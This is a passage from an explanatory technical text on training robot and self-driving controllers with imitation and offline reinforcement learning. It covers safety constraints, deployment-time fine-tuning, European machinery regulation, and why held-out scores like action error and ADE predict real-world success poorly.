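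*Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (Jauhri, Prasad and Chalvatzaki, 2026) applied this method to chunks of 16 actions on a two-armed robot with a wheeled base. A conventional controller supplied 3,000 simulated recordings per task, with randomly varied settings and noise in the joint angles. The controller approached handles well, but often reached them in a posture from which the robot could not finish opening the door. The rewards depended on task completion, how far the door or drawer had moved, and progress toward the target.

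The robot had to push open a door and drive through, close one drawer while opening another, and open a cupboard while placing an object inside. Each simulated result comes from 50 attempts.

| Controller | Door, simulated | Drawers, simulated | Cupboard, simulated | Drawers, real | Cupboard, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 86% | 68% | 52% | 13 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| Behaviour cloning | 78% | 70% | 48% | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
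| Offline reinforcement learning | 98% | 80% | 78% | 20 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

The learned controllers received no training on the real robot. With 25 attempts each, chance could explain the gap between the two on the real drawers, but it is a less likely explanation for the gap on the cupboard. The cloned controller sometimes pulled sideways hard enough to break the handle, which the team had designed to snap off under excessive force. The reward had no term for force, so any gentler handling came only from rewarding completed tasks.

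These results also relied on motion-capture markers that measured the position of the door or drawer. When Jauhri and colleagues replaced the markers with a visual tracking system, cupboard successes fell from 17 to 10. Small errors in the measured door angle made the robot stall halfway. Better use of the recordings could not make up for inaccurate measurements during operation.

Noguchi and Yamamoto used a different safeguard for driving. Their network chooses among 4,096 candidate paths, and an extra training term favours the path closest to what a human driver did near the same spot. A more common term would have favoured the noisy controllers' recorded actions, which included collisions. They tested the network in a simulator that generates realistic camera images from real drives, using 137 ordinary scenes and 20 dangerous ones in which another vehicle cut in, approached head-on or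 blocked the lane.

| Training method | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73% | 34% | 66% |
| Cloning with the human-path term | 66% | 32% | 38% |
| Offline RL, copying recorded actions | 69% | 16% | 18% |
| Offline RL, human-path term, moderately noisy data | 51% | 53% | 30% |
| Offline RL, human-path term, partly random data | 36% | 72% | 75% |

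The controller trained on moderately noisy data had the best balance of progress and safety, but it still crashed in half of the ordinary scenes. Adding random driving to the data produced a controller that drove further but crashed in three quarters of the dangerous scenes. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that driving straight looks good compared with random swerves, even where the car should stop.

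Removing the human-path term raised the collision rate in the dangerous scenes to 87 percent, as expected given the overvaluation problem. A larger penalty for crashing did not reliably help. Increasing it from 5 to 10 points cut the collision rate in those scenes from 46 to 28 percent, but at 20 points the rate rose to 37 percent and the car completed less of its route.

Noguchi and Yamamoto compared 21 combinations of data by running the resulting controllers in the simulator. Although the controllers learned only from recorded data, their developers needed closed-loop tests to find out which data and settings worked. A team without a good simulator would have to make these choices with much less evidence.

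### Setting a limit on harm

A penalty trades harm against progress, so a controller may accept a collision risk if the reward is high enough. Constrained offline learning sets a separate limit. Each recorded step has a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$, and the aim is to find the controller $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

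The cost might be 1 for every step on which the machine moves too fast or is too close to an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. A simulator can calculate this automatically, but for real recordings, someone has to define the harmful event and detect it in the sensor data. The limit $d$ applies to the average cost per run over many runs. If a collision has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, $d=0.01$ allows an average of one collision per hundred runs.

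Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven methods on 38 simulated tasks, including nine driving tasks. They rescaled costs so that 1 was the limit. Cloning all the recordings gave an average cost of 2.06 on the driving tasks. Cloning only the runs that met the limit reduced this to 0.58, but the average reward fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The average cost on one driving task was still 3.25, although every run in the training data had met the limit. Compounding error could explain this.

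Methods that estimated future costs with a critic produced controllers that were sometimes unsafe and sometimes too cautious. One of these methods, CPQ, had almost no cost on the driving tasks but also earned almost no reward. On a task with a simulated car and buttons, its cost was more than twelve times the limit. Liu and colleagues explain that if the critic underestimates the cost, training applies hardly any penalty, and if it overestimates the cost, the controller avoids useful actions too. They also tuned the methods' settings by running the controllers in the simulators, so a developer who has only recordings might get worse results.

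### Learning caution from two kinds of driving

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two small sets of demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set, instead of labels for every step. One small set is safe but possibly slow, and the other is fast but possibly unsafe. The method trains a controller to behave like the fast demonstrator, but using only the kinds of actions the safe demonstrator took in similar situations.

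A classifier first learns to distinguish steps in the safe runs from steps in the whole collection. The developers then choose a cut-off score, and only steps that score above it count as safe. For the real robot, they set the cut-off so that about 20 percent of the safe demonstrator's own steps fell below it. A second classifier estimates how typical each step is of the fast runs. Training combines the two scores into a weight for every recorded step and requires the weighted steps to fit together into runs the machine could make. The controller then learns by behaviour cloning with these weights.

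Seo and colleagues tested the method on a four-wheeled robot 75 centimetres long, with lidar sensors that measure the distance to surrounding objects. One operator used a joystick to record 114 runs, of which 10 were labelled aggressive, 10 were labelled conservative and 94 were unlabelled. The robot had to drive past two obstacles to reach a goal, at up to 1.6 metres per second. A time step counted as a violation if the nearest obstacle was within 65 centimetres, slightly more than the robot's radius of 62 centimetres.

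They compared DexDICE with four other methods, each with ten attempts on the real robot:

- BC-Safe cloned only the conservative runs.
- FBC cloned the steps that passed a safety classifier.
- DemoDICE-U tried to match how often both demonstrators took each action.
- FISOR-IL, an offline safe learning method, used costs estimated from the demonstrations.

| Method | Goals reached without collision | Average time to goal | Time steps with a violation |
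|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.81% |
| FBC | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.38% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.69% |
| FISOR-IL | 8 of 10 | 16.9 s | 4.89% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0.00% |

BC-Safe took more than twice as long as the others and came too close to obstacles, even though it copied only conservative driving. DemoDICE-U was nearly as safe as DexDICE, but it timed out twice on overly cautious detours. DexDICE avoided this because it used the conservative runs only to determine which actions were allowed, not to copy how often the operator slowed down or took a detour.

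Ten attempts in one arena are too few to show that DexDICE would beat DemoDICE-U elsewhere. Seo and colleagues also tested the controllers in closed loop in a simulator before running them on the robot. DexDICE kept its average cost within the limit on 31 of the 38 simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues had used. It did poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations or when the fast and safe demonstrations had almost nothing in common.

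The paper also proves that, with high probability, an ideal version of the controller never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes that everything the safe demonstrator did was safe and that the classifier's errors are small. The controller in the experiments differs from the ideal version because it draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which gives every possible action some probability. On six simulated tasks, about 15 percent of its actions fell outside the region the classifier had marked as safe. A filter that adjusted actions during operation reduced this to about 1 percent.

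### Situations that nobody recorded

Such a filter can fail even with unlimited computing time, because the machine may reach a situation where no possible action resembles a recorded safe one. Pessimism and safety limits make the controller less likely to choose actions that lead there. But another driver who runs a red light can put the car in such a situation whatever the controller chose, and the controller then still needs a good action.

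Changing the training objective cannot supply that action if neither the recordings nor the developers' knowledge contains the necessary information. For example, two cars that differ only in their stopping distance on ice would produce the same recordings on dry roads, like the two machines in the earlier proof. To choose a safe speed on ice, the developers would need data from icy roads or a simulator that models them correctly. They could instead add a rule that keeps the car off icy roads.

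## Why the controller is usually not fine-tuned after deployment

A deployed controller can collect data that its developers lacked, such as a car's stopping distances on ice. With online fine-tuning, the controller would use this data to update its own weights while in service. Learning from its own actions can improve a controller greatly, but developers rarely allow this in working cars or robot arms because the learning process can cause harm and every update puts an untested controller into operation.

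### Correcting the controller's own mistakes

DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues proposed against compounding error, works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first controller on the recordings.
2. That controller runs on the machine. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, because a poor controller wanders into situations that a better one would never reach.
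3. For every situation in the run, the expert gives the action that would have been right.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. After several rounds, they keep the controller that performs best in validation.

After enough rounds, at least one of the controllers has an extra cost, compared with the expert, of at most

$$uT\varepsilon_N+\text{a constant}.$$

As before, $T$ is the length of the task and $u$ is an upper bound on the loss from a single mistake. The new term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the lowest average error any single available controller could reach over the situations met in all $N$ rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$.

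The proof treats each round as a move in a repeated game. With retraining on all the data so far, the average error across rounds approaches that of the best single controller chosen in hindsight. Each round's error is measured in situations the current controller reached, so a low error means the controller drives well in closed loop.

The bound helps only if $\varepsilon_N$ is small. $\varepsilon_N$ can be larger than the error of plain cloning, because the network has to match the expert in more varied situations. The proof also relies on a convexity condition that neural networks generally don't meet.

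### A small car on a dirt track

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) compared DAgger with cloning on a physical one-fifth-scale car weighing 22 kilograms. The expert was a program that recalculated the best steering and throttle 50 times a second, using positioning and motion sensors worth more than $6,000. The learned network had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors worth less than $500. It had to drive for one minute, or 3,000 steps, around a track about 3 metres wide.

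For cloning, the team recorded one to four minutes of the expert's driving. For DAgger, they started with the controller cloned from one minute of data and added another minute in each of three rounds. At every step the software randomly picked the expert or the network to drive, and the expert's share fell from 60 to 36 to 21 percent over those rounds. The recordings always stored the expert's command, even when the network was driving.

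| Training | Data | Average speed | Share of the minute completed | Steering error | Throttle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 min | 4.97 m/s | 100% | 0.092 | 0.124 |
| Cloning | 2 min | 6.02 m/s | 51% | 0.162 | 0.055 |
| Cloning | 3 min | 5.79 m/s | 53% | 0.193 | 0.071 |
| Cloning | 4 min | 5.95 m/s | 69% | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| DAgger, round 1 | 2 min | 6.02 m/s | 100% | 0.112 | 0.067 |
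| DAgger, round 2 | 3 min | 5.89 m/s | 100% | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| DAgger, round 3 | 4 min | 6.07 m/s | 100% | 0.073 | 0.055 |

Each row averages three runs. All nine DAgger runs finished at about the expert's speed of 6.05 metres per second. Training the cloned controller on more expert driving did not stop the car from crashing, because the expert rarely went near the part of the boundary that the car hit. The controller cloned from one minute of data finished only because it drove nearly a fifth slower than the expert. It had the same average error over steering and throttle as the controller cloned from two minutes, which crashed about halfway.

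The experiment included only three runs on one track, and the track changed as crashes shifted its edges. Its expert was also unusually convenient, because it was a program that could label every camera image at once. A human driver relies on feeling the car respond and cannot easily judge from a still image how far to turn the wheel. Pan and colleagues warn that DAgger can do as badly as cloning when the expert is human. In a common variant, human-gated DAgger, a person watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong, and the software records those corrections.

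### Practice on a real arm

Reinforcement learning can also make a robot better than its demonstrator. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes arms trained this way on tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling a shelf. The system, HIL-SERL, stores human demonstrations and corrections separately from the robot's own attempts, and each training step draws equally from both.

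Practice also allows the critic's overestimates to be corrected, which a fixed dataset does not.

After training, the arms succeeded in every test on all 12 individual tasks, while controllers cloned from the same amount of human data succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average. The gain was largest on the hardest tasks. Success rose from 2 to 100 percent at fitting a timing belt, but only from 95 to 100 percent at clipping in a cable. The arms also took an average of 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt, which took 6.

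These results depended on close supervision and a prepared workspace:

- A person watched the arm and corrected it with a handheld controller, often at first and less as it improved.
- The team gave each task 20 to 30 demonstrations, except the one in which the arm whips a block out of a tower, which had 30 demonstrations and no live corrections.
- A separate network judged success from camera images. It typically learned from about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and was right more than 95 percent of the time.
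- A person or a scripted motion reset the scene between attempts.
- In tasks with contact, a low-level controller made the arm behave like a spring and limited how far the commanded position could run ahead of the actual one. At a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, for example, a limit of 1 centimetre keeps the spring force to 10 newtons.

Training could also become unstable if the operator often took over for long stretches and finished the task, because the critic then overvalued the robot's actions that preceded the operator's success.

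Later methods still rely on people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts each of its five real-arm tasks with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier human-in-the-loop systems for not explicitly addressing robustness to visual changes, which matters if the lighting or the parts differ from those in training.

HIL-SERL also completed its training before the final tests. A factory could train an arm this way, freeze the weights and put the arm to work. The results are good evidence that training on real hardware works, but they do not show that the arm could safely keep learning on a production line.

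### What a working machine lacks

To find better actions, the controller has to try actions other than the one it currently prefers. HIL-SERL deliberately varies the arm's actions during training. A bad action in a laboratory may bend a connector, but a car would have to experiment among other road users. Even with the small off-road car, Pan and colleagues reported that one poor decision could lead to weeks of repairs. They stopped runs by remote control when a crash was imminent and left those runs out of the training data.

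A robot arm can put a memory card back and try again, but a car cannot recreate the traffic at a junction to try a different gap. A production line could reset some scenes automatically, though a failed attempt may already have damaged the product. If an attendant has to watch and reset every machine, much of the benefit of automation is lost.

Rewards can also be hard to measure. A camera can show whether a robot arm has put a card in its slot, but reaching the destination doesn't show that a car drove safely, because it may have frightened a cyclist on the way. Collisions give a clearer signal, but they are too harmful to learn from and, in a good system, too rare. If a success detector misclassifies some failures as successes, reinforcement learning can train the controller to repeat them.

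Practice also wears out equipment. At five to eight seconds per attempt, the 1.5 hours of training for memory-card insertion allow several hundred insertions. A laboratory can replace a worn slot, but a factory would use up its own products and tools.

### Computers built to run the network

Manufacturers choose onboard computers to run a trained network on time, but training the same network takes far more memory. Running a vision-language-action model with 5 billion weights takes about 10 gigabytes to store the weights at 16-bit precision. A common way of training all of them also stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight. The total is then about 16 bytes per weight, or 80 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. Training on the same processor could also delay the commands that keep the machine under control.

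Smaller networks take much less computing power to fine-tune, and developers can fine-tune only a small part of a large one. The training can also run on a computer outside the robot or vehicle. In HIL-SERL, one process trains the network and periodically sends new weights to a separate process that controls the arm. Computing power is therefore a matter of cost and design, and a better onboard computer would not remove the other obstacles.

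### New weights need new evidence

Test results apply to the weights the engineers tested, and a small change to those weights can matter in closed loop. Suppose a deviation would grow by 10 percent per step without correction, and the controller subtracts 15 percentage points, so the deviation shrinks by 5 percent per step. If fine-tuning weakens the correction to 5 points, the deviation grows by 5 percent per step. At a deviation of 1 millimetre, the old and new corrections differ by only 0.1 millimetres. After 50 steps, the deviation is about 0.08 millimetres with the old weights and about 11 millimetres with the new ones.

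Training on new data can also make the controller worse at tasks it already handled well. A week of motorway driving contains few roundabouts, so an update that fits the motorway data better may make the car worse at roundabouts, with no immediate sign. Higher scores on recordings do not rule this out, since one fine-tuned driving model scored higher on recordings and then failed on the road.

If 500 cars each learn from their own journeys, the operator soon has 500 different controllers. Data from one car is then weaker evidence about the others, and after an accident investigators need the exact weights in use at the time. If the controller is frozen, data from every car is evidence about the same network.

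One response is to base the safety case on a separate guard that works whatever the learned controller does. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) tested this on a real four-legged robot in *Real-DRL*. A learning controller runs the robot while the robot's state stays inside an inner region, and a controller based on a physical model takes over at the edge of that region. For instance, if the robot's body must stay within 10 centimetres of its normal height, the takeover could happen at 6 centimetres, leaving 4 centimetres to allow for delays in sensing, computing and movement.

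The model-based controller brings the robot back, and the learner trains on recordings of these recoveries as well as on its own attempts. After practising in a simulator and then for 20 episodes of 15 seconds on the real robot, the learner stayed within the limits with the model-based controller switched off. On a simulated outdoor course, the model-based controller alone finished in 55.5 seconds without falling or colliding, and the full system took 45.3 seconds.

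Mao and colleagues proved that their takeover controller keeps the robot within its safety limits if the physical model's error stays below a known bound. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail in conditions such as snow squalls, and they added a mechanism that estimates the error and compensates for it. The limits must also be expressed in quantities the robot can measure, such as height and speed. Keeping a leaning bottle upright is harder because the takeover controller first has to recognise the bottle and predict how it will move. For hazards these limits don't cover, each new version of the learned controller still needs its own evidence of safety.

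### Learning in service and the law

European rules do not prohibit learning in service, but they make it difficult. For cars, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates to approved vehicle types in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates, and before each release it must determine whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the approval authority must extend the approval or issue a new one. A controller that changed its own weights every evening would create software versions that nobody had assessed.

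Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The provider must guard against feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. But these provisions do not apply directly to approved cars, which the Act leaves mostly to vehicle law.

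Machinery, including industrial arms, is now in a similar position. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Article 3 of that regulation requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that these additions must apply from 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. The French occupational-safety body Eurogip points out that existing safety requirements for machinery still apply in the meantime.

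The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), does not cover motor vehicles. It applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions, a machinery-compliance firm, reports that a correction moved this date by six days. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that need assessment by an independent body. Two of these are safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine, where machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function.

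A safety function is one that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift truck that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. A network that only guides an arm's grasping, while separate equipment protects people, may fall outside both categories.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and there are two readings:

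- On the narrow reading, it means a system that goes on learning in service. A manufacturer could then avoid these two categories by freezing the weights.
- On the broad reading, it covers any system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, so a frozen network that stops a machine when it detects a person would still need independent assessment.

Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, because a trained network can be unpredictable even with fixed weights. Intertek sells certification services, so it would benefit if more products needed assessment. The wording fits the narrow reading better, since a frozen network does not evolve. But the concerns behind the new rules support both readings. One was that software updates change a machine after sale, and another was that manufacturers may be unable to fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

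Official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors had not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions by November 2026. The Commission confirmed in the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the finished guide will not be binding. The minutes also confirm that for these categories a manufacturer cannot replace the independent assessment with its own declaration. A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading may therefore have to obtain an assessment later.

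A factory that fine-tunes a controller itself might be making a "substantial modification" under the regulation. This is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Retraining that the manufacturer planned would not meet this definition. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, notes that under the new definitions, those who modify machinery will have to assess the risks.

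### Collect, retrain, release

As a compromise, developers usually keep the controller frozen while machines are in service and retrain a copy centrally. The machines record what happens, especially when a person has to take over. The developers train the copy on these recordings, test it and release it as a new frozen version. They can discard faulty recordings, combine data from many machines and go back to the old version if the new one does badly.

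*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence collected data from a robot's attempts at tasks and used it to retrain a vision-language-action model. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and operators sometimes take over to correct the robot. A second network then learns to estimate how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.

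Those estimates show which actions helped. If the network predicts 100 more steps at one moment and 80 more ten steps later, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. Training labels an action positive if its advantage, the number of steps saved, exceeds a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. Human corrections are always labelled positive. The controller learns from all the data, with the label as an extra input. In use, it always receives the positive label, so it favours the kind of action that worked better than predicted.

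Collecting data and retraining more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. One round was often enough for a significant improvement. Amin and colleagues started each round from the original pretrained model because this helped prevent the controller from drifting over several rounds.

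These figures measure speed and task success, not whether the robot also became gentler or safer. The method also needed people to judge the robot's attempts, and corrections alone were not enough. Operators could prevent large mistakes by taking over, but this disrupted the robot's work and did little to improve finer points such as speed.

A controller retrained this way can learn from mistakes that the original demonstrators never made. But until the developers have retrained and tested a replacement, the operator can only work around a known fault, for example by keeping the cars off the roads where it occurs.

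## Scoring a controller on held-out recordings

Held-out scoring, also called offline or open-loop evaluation, is usually the first test of a new or retrained controller. It needs no car or arm, so it is cheap and cannot damage anything. It is useful for tracking a network's training but gives much weaker evidence of how the controller will perform in use, because the controller's actions do not affect the inputs it receives next.

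### What the scores measure

Validation loss is the training loss calculated on held-out recordings. For a network trained with the squared-error formula given earlier, this is the average squared distance between its actions and the demonstrator's.

Diffusion and flow-matching networks are trained to remove noise added to recorded actions, and their loss measures how well they do this, averaged over all noise levels. In use, the controller produces an action by starting from pure noise and removing it in several steps. The loss does not measure the quality of that action, and it is not comparable with the loss of a network trained by squared error.

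Action error does compare the finished actions. For each recorded moment, the comparison covers every joint at every step that the machine would carry out before the next prediction. If this gives $M$ pairs of numbers in total, with $\hat a_i$ from the controller and $a_i$ from the demonstrator, then

$$\text{action error}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lvert \hat a_i-a_i\rvert .$$

For a driving network that outputs a path, the usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE). It is the mean distance between the planned positions $\hat p_k$ and the recorded positions $p_k$ at $K$ moments:

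$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat p_k-p_k\rVert .$$

The Autoware Foundation's robotaxi group, for example, reported an ADE of 0.745 metres over three seconds for its open-source driving network in *AutoE2E* (2026). The group adds that it has not yet demonstrated validated closed-loop driving with the network. One of the network's inputs was the intended route, which the developers had reconstructed from the path the driver took, so this input revealed part of the path the network had to predict.

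### A safer path can score worse

KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example in which the recorded car drives at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h. The planned car falls 8.3 metres further behind the recorded one every second, so its average displacement error (ADE) over eight points half a second apart is 18.75 metres. A second plan keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right and leaves the road, yet its ADE is only 0.90 metres.

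Like the training loss, the ADE has no term for the edge of the road. It also counts any departure from the recording as an error, even when the controller's choice was just as good.

Networks that ignore the scene also score well when errors are averaged over ordinary driving. About 75 percent of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, involve simple straight driving. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), a network given only the car's own motion, and no images, matched the best displacement errors on these recordings.

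### 930 attempts with a real arm

Researchers have rarely checked held-out scores against a real robot's success. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, did so with a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study compared four families of controller:

- ACT, the chunk-predicting network described earlier
- Diffusion Policy, which generates an action chunk by removing noise step by step
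- SmolVLA, a small pretrained vision-language-action model
- π0.5, of which Cowling trained only the action expert

Cowling collected 225 teleoperated demonstrations, held out 25, and trained controllers on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the others. Some Diffusion Policy networks learned from the full recordings, and others from recordings trimmed to remove the idle moments before the operator's first movement. In total, 82 trained networks made 930 attempts on the real arm.

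More demonstrations raised the success rate in every family. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Held-out action error fell by 31 to 40 percent between 12 and 200 demonstrations, so within each family lower error was associated with more success.

Cowling tested whether the error helped predict success once the number of demonstrations was known, by simulating results in which success depended on that number alone. The table gives rank correlations between error and success, where −1 means that lower error always went with more success and 0 means no relation.

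| Controller | Observed | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among networks with equally many demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, full recordings | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The observed correlations are about what the number of demonstrations alone would produce, and chance could easily explain every value in the last column. A developer who knew how many demonstrations each network had learned from would have learned nothing more from its score. The ball positions suggest that the score is so closely linked to the number of demonstrations because held-out balls lie closer to training balls when there are more demonstrations. The typical held-out ball lay 19 millimetres from the nearest training ball with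 12 demonstrations and 5 millimetres away with 200.

Between families, controllers with lower error tended to do worse on the arm. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

Unequal horizons explain part of this. Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps, SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50, and Diffusion Policy over 24. Actions further in the future are harder to predict, which raised ACT's error. But SmolVLA and π0.5, which had the same horizon and almost the same error with 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), succeeded in 38 percent and 73 percent of attempts.

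### The arm that never starts

In the most common failure, the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 96 percent of attempts by Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings, 47 percent of those by SmolVLA, and 9 percent of those by Diffusion Policy trained on trimmed recordings. It never happened with ACT or π0.5.

A set of demonstrations cannot contain a case where the arm never starts, because the operator always moved in the end. Held-out scoring also shows the controller every later image, whatever actions it chose before. A network that would never start the arm still receives images of the arm halfway to the ball, and it scores well on them if it chooses the right next action. Only the images from before the first movement resemble the situation in which it gets stuck, and the operator was holding still in those, so holding still counts as correct. The inertia problem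 in stopped cars has the same form.

As with the copycat car at the traffic light, the few images in which the operator starts to move hardly affect the average.

Cowling compared four pairs of Diffusion Policy networks that differed only in whether their recordings had been trimmed. Trimming raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The networks trained on trimmed recordings scored slightly worse on held-out data, although the held-out images also differed. Four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts, while their action errors differed by about 1 percent.

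When the arm moved, action error helped predict success. For SmolVLA, the correlation between the two in these attempts was −0.81, though the number of demonstrations may again explain part of this. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71 percent of the attempts in which the arm moved and π0.5 in 73 percent, consistent with their similar action errors.

Validation loss was less useful than action error. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss rose to between two and five times its initial value during training, while action error stayed level or fell by up to 29 percent. Cowling's explanation is that these networks learn to pull noisy inputs toward memorised actions, which makes many individual denoising steps worse on unfamiliar images, though the last step still produces a suitable action. A developer who kept the version with the lowest validation loss would have stopped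 a tenth of the way through training, when action error was up to 41 percent higher than at the end.

Cowling recommends action error for deciding when to stop training and for detecting faulty runs, but not for choosing between controllers. The study has several limits:

- It covered one task on one arm in one laboratory.
- Most networks made only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points.
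- Cowling tested only the final version of each network, so the results do not show whether success followed action error during training.
- The room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. In brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings started the arm in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same networks in dim light.

The change in lighting accounts for some of the 3-in-110 result, but held-out recordings made in the original light could not have revealed the controller's sensitivity to lighting either. The study proves that a nearly useless controller can have the lowest error, but it cannot show how often this happens with other tasks.

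Cowling also proposes that developers show the network the opening images of each held-out recording, with the arm at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has yet tested this check against real attempts.

### Steering error and driving

Driving researchers had found a similar gap years earlier. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator while an expert program controlled the throttle and brake. They compared each network's steering error on recordings with its success rate on 25 trips.

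In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in magnitude. The team had excluded the half of the networks with the worst errors, which tends to weaken a correlation. But developers choose among the better networks, so this is the comparison that matters to them.

Improving the recordings raised the correlation more than improving the scoring formula did. When the expert's recordings included steering disturbances and corrections, the correlation rose to 0.54. Adding two cameras, angled 30 degrees to the left and right, raised it to 0.77. These recordings tested the networks on views that a car would have only after leaving the expert's path.

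Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most trips. A brief, large steering error in a turn can cause a crash while barely changing the average error. Codevilla and colleagues therefore counted how often the error exceeded a tenth of the expert's steering angle. The network that drove best ranked first on this measure in 10 of 12 comparisons, and on squared error in 6.

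The improvement did not carry over well to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 network variants on longer CARLA routes. The same measure had a correlation of 0.56 with a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

Aich and colleagues reached 0.69 by giving more weight to moments when the network was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much its outputs varied. But on longer routes with a small real car, plain action error had a higher correlation with the driving score than the weighted error did.

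### Simulating a plan for four seconds

NAVSIM, now the main benchmark for end-to-end driving networks, replaces the distance from the recorded path with a short simulation. The network receives sensor data from one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple model of a car then follows this path on a map, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the first version, the score for each scene is

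$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

- $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- $TTC$ is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision and 1 otherwise.
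- $C$ measures comfort.

A plan that is safe and comfortable but makes only 70 percent of the possible progress scores $(3.5+5+2)/12$, or about 0.88, while a plan that leaves the road scores 0. This scoring corrects the ranking in KE:SAI's example.

The benchmark also excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a car that does so scores 20.6 out of 100. A network that gets no images scores 65.6, while the first camera-based networks scored about 84, so a network has to use its sensors to do well. The recorded human drivers scored 94.8.

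But the network plans only once, and everyone else moves as recorded, even a driver whom the car cuts off. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes this first version as open-loop evaluation, even though it uses simulation. The score also doesn't account for how much memory the network needs or how long it takes to produce a plan.

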